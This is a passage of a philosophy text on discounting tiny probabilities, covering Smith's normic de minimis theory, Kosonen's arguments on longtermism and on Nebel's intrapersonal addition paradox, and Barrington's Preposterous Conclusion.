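In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (not the Nicholas Smith discussed earlier) changes what agents may ignore. He begins with a small-scale version of the accumulation problem. One house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half, and the owner ignores risks below 1 in 15,000. The blue and brown risks are each 1 in 20,000, so an owner who lists them separately is allowed to drill, but one who lists them together as "asbestos" is not.

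Smith proposes ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would call for special explanation if they occurred. A fatal accident on a short drive would need such an explanation, perhaps failed brakes, but the drawing of a particular lottery ticket would not, however many tickets there are. In the formal theory, the possibility that at least one of two events happens is only as abnormal as the less abnormal event. Abnormality therefore does not add up as probability does, and listing the two kinds of asbestos separately makes no difference.

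How this theory handles Asteroid depends on the crews' evidence. In a later paper, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith argues that a low average level of radon in building materials does not make a high level abnormal. By the same reasoning, a crew that knows only that 1 shot in 20,000 succeeds has no grounds for ignoring a hit. But car journeys remain a problem. If a million drivers each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 63%. Yet each driver may ignore their own risk, and on Smith's axioms even the occurrence of at least one accident can count as abnormal. Smith does not require drivers to ignore the risk, and also allows them to maximise expected utility, but they could still all choose to ignore it.

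### Kosonen's dilemma about longtermism

*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) applies collective difference-making to longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally because it determines most of the expected value of our acts. A donor with $10,000 can save about 2.5 lives by funding malaria prevention, or reduce the risk of an AI-driven catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. If more than 25 billion future lives are at stake, funding AI safety has the higher expected value. A state discounter ignores such a small chance of making a difference and gives to malaria prevention. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this argument the strongest of three against longtermism that start from discounting.

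Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, whether or not collective difference-making is correct. If it is correct, the donor must consider what all donors can do together, and $1 billion would reduce the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. If it is not, discounters cannot avoid each-we dilemmas, so discounting is implausible.

The two figures are illustrative inputs from 2021 and 2022, not measurements of what donations achieve. Kosonen takes the assumptions behind them from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Donors would need to spend $10 billion at the same rate of success to reach Buffon's threshold.

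A discounter might also reject the other half of the dilemma by accepting each-we dilemmas as a drawback of the view. A theory can be consistent even if it has bad results when everyone follows it, and Barrett argues that fanatical theories have comparable troubles. Parfit thought each-we dilemmas did not refute the self-interest theory, which concerns what is rational for each individual, but did count against moral theories, because morality is supposed to work for people collectively. So a discounter concerned only with individual rationality has some room to accept them. Someone who offers discounting as a guide to doing good has much less, and must hold that 100,000 well-meaning crews were each right to avoid a trivial sacrifice even though the asteroid killed everyone.

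Even a discounter who accepts this can't dismiss longtermism for every donor because, as Kosonen notes, some people can give enough to have a non-negligible effect on their own. With Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, each of 100,000 people with $10,000 may ignore the risk of an AI catastrophe, but a single foundation with $1 billion must take it into account.

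## One act, many people at tiny risk: Kosonen on the addition paradox

Critics of discounting argue against it by pointing out that small chances add up. Kosonen also uses this point to defend discounting, in answer to a paradox in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. In this defence, the chances add up over the people one act may affect.

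### From one life to a population

Derek Parfit gave the name Repugnant Conclusion to the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. This follows from total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare. Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion, while ten trillion people at level 2 have 20 trillion.

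Parfit's mere addition paradox reaches the same conclusion without assuming total utilitarianism, so rejecting that theory is not enough to escape it. *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (Nebel 2019) gives a version with the same figures. The first step raises the ten billion people to level 111 and adds 9.99 trillion others at level 1. This seems to be an improvement, since it benefits everyone in the original population and the extra lives are worth living. The second step puts everyone at level 2, which raises the total from 11.1 trillion to 20 trillion and removes the inequality. If both steps are improvements and "better than" is transitive, the ten trillion drab lives are better than the ten billion good ones.

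Nebel's own argument starts with a couple who have three options and can conceive only one possible child, Sally. A "mediocre" life is one barely worth living.

| | State 1 (tiny probability) | State 2 (almost certain) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Wonderful life | Sally never exists |
| Improved gamble | Slightly better wonderful life | Worse mediocre life |
| Safe option | Mediocre life | Mediocre life |

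The improved gamble seems better for Sally than the original because it gives her a better life in state 1 and, in state 2, a life worth living instead of nonexistence. But if state 1 is improbable enough, the safe option seems better for her than the improved gamble, which almost certainly gives her a less comfortable life. By transitivity, the safe option is also better for her than the original gamble. Nebel calls this the Intrapersonal Repugnant Conclusion: a sure mediocre life is better for a person than a small enough chance of a wonderful life and otherwise no life. He doesn't find it repugnant in itself.

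The second stage uses ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for each person, given the risks each faces. To keep the example small, Nebel assumes that even a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life is worse for a person than a sure mediocre life. The three states below are equally likely, and only the people listed exist.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
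|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann: wonderful | Ann: wonderful | Ann: wonderful |
| A* | Bob: wonderful | Cat: wonderful | Dan: wonderful |
| Z | Bob, Cat, Dan: mediocre | Bob, Cat, Dan: mediocre | Bob, Cat, Dan: mediocre |

A and A* are equally good, because each guarantees one wonderful life and it shouldn't matter whose it is. Z is better than A* for Bob, Cat and Dan, since each would exchange a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life for a sure mediocre one. Ex ante Pareto implies that Z is better than A* overall, and so better than A. So three mediocre lives are better than one wonderful life. The same reasoning works with smaller probabilities and more people. If a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful life is worse than a sure mediocre one, ten quadrillion mediocre lives are better than ten billion wonderful ones.

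Nebel needs only a restricted form of ex ante Pareto, which he calls Weak Pareto for Equal Risk. It applies when everyone who might exist has the same chances, and everyone who does exist is equally well off. He supports it by induction. If only one person might exist, and a prospect is better for that person, it is surely better overall. Suppose the principle holds for any number n of possible people, and add one more person for whom the prospect is also better. There seems to be no reason for this addition to reverse the ranking. Inequality could explain a reversal, but these prospects never involve any. So the principle should hold for n + 1 people, and therefore for any number.

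### Kosonen's reply

Someone who thinks that no number of mediocre lives can be as good as enough wonderful ones might try to block the first stage, by insisting that any chance of a wonderful life is better for Sally than a sure mediocre life. Nebel calls this absurdly reckless. Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, instead accepts the Intrapersonal Repugnant Conclusion and rejects the Pareto step. A discounter ignores Sally's tiny chance of a wonderful life, so the gamble amounts to her never existing, and the safe option is better for her. (This assumes that a life worth living can be better for someone than never existing, which many philosophers deny.)

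Suppose many couples face the same choice, with independent chances. The discounter uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and each possible child has a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful life if the parents gamble. With 100 couples, the chance of at least one wonderful life is just under 1 in 10,000, so the discounter ignores it. With 101 couples, it rises to about 1 in 9,900, and the discounter must count it. Each child's own chance is still one in a million, so the safe option remains better for every child. But the gamble may now be better overall because of the 101st person, although Nebel thought no single person could make that difference.

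Whether it is better overall depends on a further premise, which Kosonen calls Risky Non-Repugnance. Under this premise, any non-negligible chance of at least one very good life is better than the certainty of any number of lives at some low positive level. With Buffon's threshold, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one wonderful life, with nobody existing otherwise, would be better than a trillion people with mediocre lives for certain. With Monton's threshold, a chance of about 1 in 2 quadrillion would be enough.

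Kosonen replies that the premise seems less strange if the low lives last ten seconds and contain only a faintly positive emotion, and that by definition these are chances an agent should take seriously. Maximising expected total welfare also has hard consequences. That theory would choose many terrible lives for certain, plus a tiny chance of enough barely good lives, over any number of very good lives for certain. This comparison helps only if we must choose between the two theories, and Kosonen allows that views that imply Risky Non-Repugnance may have worse implications elsewhere.

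A weaker preference is enough for the reply to work. A discounter can break the induction by preferring a 1 in 9,900 chance of one wonderful life to 101 sure mediocre lives. Even that is demanding for anyone who measures all lives on one scale, because the wonderful life would have to be about a million times as good as a mediocre one. Total utilitarians who discount could accept such a ratio, but they already accept the Repugnant Conclusion and don't need the reply. It mainly helps people who think wonderful lives are better in kind than mediocre ones.

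Kosonen grants that the chances in Nebel's second stage are not independent. In A*, it is certain that exactly one of Bob, Cat and Dan will have a wonderful life. But this concession barely weakens the reply, because mutually exclusive chances add up even faster than independent ones. If a million possible people have mutually exclusive one-in-a-million chances of a wonderful life, each chance is negligible, but it is certain that one of them will have such a life. A discounter can therefore say that the safe option is better for each of the million and still prefer, overall, the option that guarantees one wonderful life.

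### Celebratory Gunfire

Kosonen also argues that discounters must reject ex ante Pareto whatever they think about mediocre lives. In Celebratory Gunfire, someone shoots into the air above a crowd, and everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement. Suppose each of 45,000 people has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being hit when the bullet comes down. The bullet can hit only one of them, so the chances add up to a 90% probability that it hits somebody.

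For a discounter with Buffon's threshold, each person's risk counts as zero, leaving only the excitement, so the shot is better for everyone. Ex ante Pareto then implies that the shot is better overall, although it will very probably injure or kill someone for a brief thrill. To condemn it, the discounter must give up ex ante Pareto. An agent who maximises expected value has no such conflict. If being hit would shorten a person's life by forty years, a 1 in 50,000 chance of being hit shortens it by about seven hours in expectation, so the shot is in no one's interest. With Monton's much lower threshold, each person in a real crowd would also have to count the risk.

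The gunfire case counts against ex ante Pareto in general, but not against Nebel's restricted form. The bullet leaves one person much worse off than the rest, and Nebel's principle does not cover prospects with that kind of inequality. If the same people exist whatever happens, and they always fare equally well, each person's risk is the same as the group's, so small individual risks do not add up to a large one for the group. Kosonen's reply to Nebel therefore needs the case of the 101 couples, where it is uncertain who will exist.

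### The gap between each and all

Kosonen calls the gap between what is good for individuals and what is good overall "a price to pay" for discounting. In Celebratory Gunfire, a discounter who forbids the shot must admit that firing it would have been better for every person in the crowd. If the people in the crowd were all discounters concerned with their own good, they would all vote for the shot.

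The gap also raises the problem of many agents again. In Kosonen's view, Sally's parents may choose the safe option even if many other couples face the same choice, because parents may put their own child's good before what is best overall. If three million couples do this, three million children will have mediocre lives, whereas if all the couples had gambled, the chance of at least one wonderful life would have been about 95%. According to Risky Non-Repugnance, the gamble was better overall, and a clinic choosing impartially for all the couples would have had to take it.

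Each couple did what was best for their child, so these parents have not failed by their own standard. But impartial couples who considered only their own one-in-a-million chance would also choose the safe option, and together they would do worse by the standard they share. They are in an each-we dilemma, like the crews in Asteroid. Collective difference-making would require them all to gamble, and on average only three of the three million children would then exist.

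### Whether to keep the Pareto step

Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives a new version of the argument that does not assume the improved gamble is better for Sally. Opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion who doubt that claim therefore can't avoid the choice about Pareto by attacking the first stage. Francis concludes that rejecting the Pareto step is the only serious way to block the argument.

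Another of Francis's cases assumes almost nothing except Pareto. It involves a million equally likely states and 999,999 groups, each of ten billion possible people. In each of the first 999,999 states, a different group exists on its own. In the last state, all the groups exist.

| | Each of the first 999,999 states | Last state |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | One group: wonderful lives | All groups: worse mediocre lives |
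| Prospect 2 | One group: mediocre lives | All groups: wonderful lives |

Each person exists in two of the million states. Both prospects give them a wonderful life in one state and a mediocre life in the other, but the mediocre life is slightly better under prospect 2. Prospect 2 is therefore better for everyone, and Weak Pareto for Equal Risk ranks it higher. But prospect 1 almost certainly produces ten billion wonderful lives, while prospect 2 almost certainly produces ten billion mediocre ones. A discounter with Buffon's threshold can reject the Pareto ranking on Kosonen's grounds, by ignoring the last state when ranking the prospects overall.

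Francis mentions Kosonen's grounds for rejecting Pareto but leans towards keeping the principle and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Accepting the conclusion answers every argument for it, whereas rejecting Pareto does not resolve Parfit's mere addition paradox. Discounting small probabilities can't resolve it either, because the paradox compares populations directly and involves no probabilities.

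Nebel suggests a different reason to doubt the Pareto step. We may value love, creative work and the other things in wonderful lives partly for their own sake, not only because they are good for the people who have them. A world without them could then be worse even if it was better for everyone. This would explain how Pareto could fail without appealing to a threshold, although Nebel is uncomfortable with caring more about what lives contain than about the people who live them.

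### The Preposterous Conclusion

In *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, Barrington (2022) objects to combining discounting with the view that some number of great lives is better than any number of lesser ones. Barrington's example sets the threshold for ignoring a probability at one in a million. It counts a life as great if its welfare level is at least 80, with hell at −100 and heaven at 100.

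| | State 1 (0.0999%) | State 2 (0.0001%) | A million other states (99.9% in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | −100 | 80 | −100 |
| Prospect Z | Just under 80 | Just under 80 | 100 |

Each of the million other states has a probability just below the threshold, so a state discounter ignores them all. In the two remaining states, Z never quite gives a great life, while A has a non-negligible chance of one. An agent who puts great lives above everything else therefore prefers A, even though A has a 99.9999% chance of leading to hell and Z has a 99.9% chance of leading to heaven. Barrington then lets these outcomes include any number of people. This gives the Preposterous Conclusion that near-certain hell for all of them is better than near-certain heaven.

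Half of this mechanism is splitting a large probability into negligible pieces, as with the blue and brown asbestos in Martin Smith's example. Kosonen's argument in the 2022 thesis refers readers to Barrington's objection without answering it, but tail discounting, which the thesis also develops, deals with the splitting. Because tail discounting uses total chances, it counts nearly all of the 99.9% chance of heaven and ranks Z above A. Barrington notes that a view that considers the total chance of a great life would escape the problem, but finds it unclear how such a view could still ignore long shots. Tail discounting can, because it ignores a great life whenever the total chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold. It also preserves the reply to Nebel, because the 101 couples' combined chance is above the threshold.

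The other half of the mechanism is the absolute priority given to great lives. Even with tail discounting, an agent who maximises the chance of a great life would give up a certain life at level 79.9 for a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of a life at level 80 and otherwise hell. Giving the same priority to avoiding lives at −80 or below would rule out this gamble, but Barrington can replace hell with a life at −79.9.

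Risky Non-Repugnance does not require such a choice. It compares great lives with low positive ones and does not cover hell or lives just short of great, so a discounter can accept it and still count suffering in full. But the discounter must say where the priority of great lives begins, and requiring a gap of, say, 25 points isn't enough. Enough lives at level 60 would then be better than any given number at 80, and enough at 40 would be better than those. By transitivity, enough lives at 40 would be better than the lives at 80, which the priority was supposed to prevent. Anyone who gives great lives this priority, whether or not they discount small probabilities, has to explain how it can begin between two nearly equal levels of welfare.
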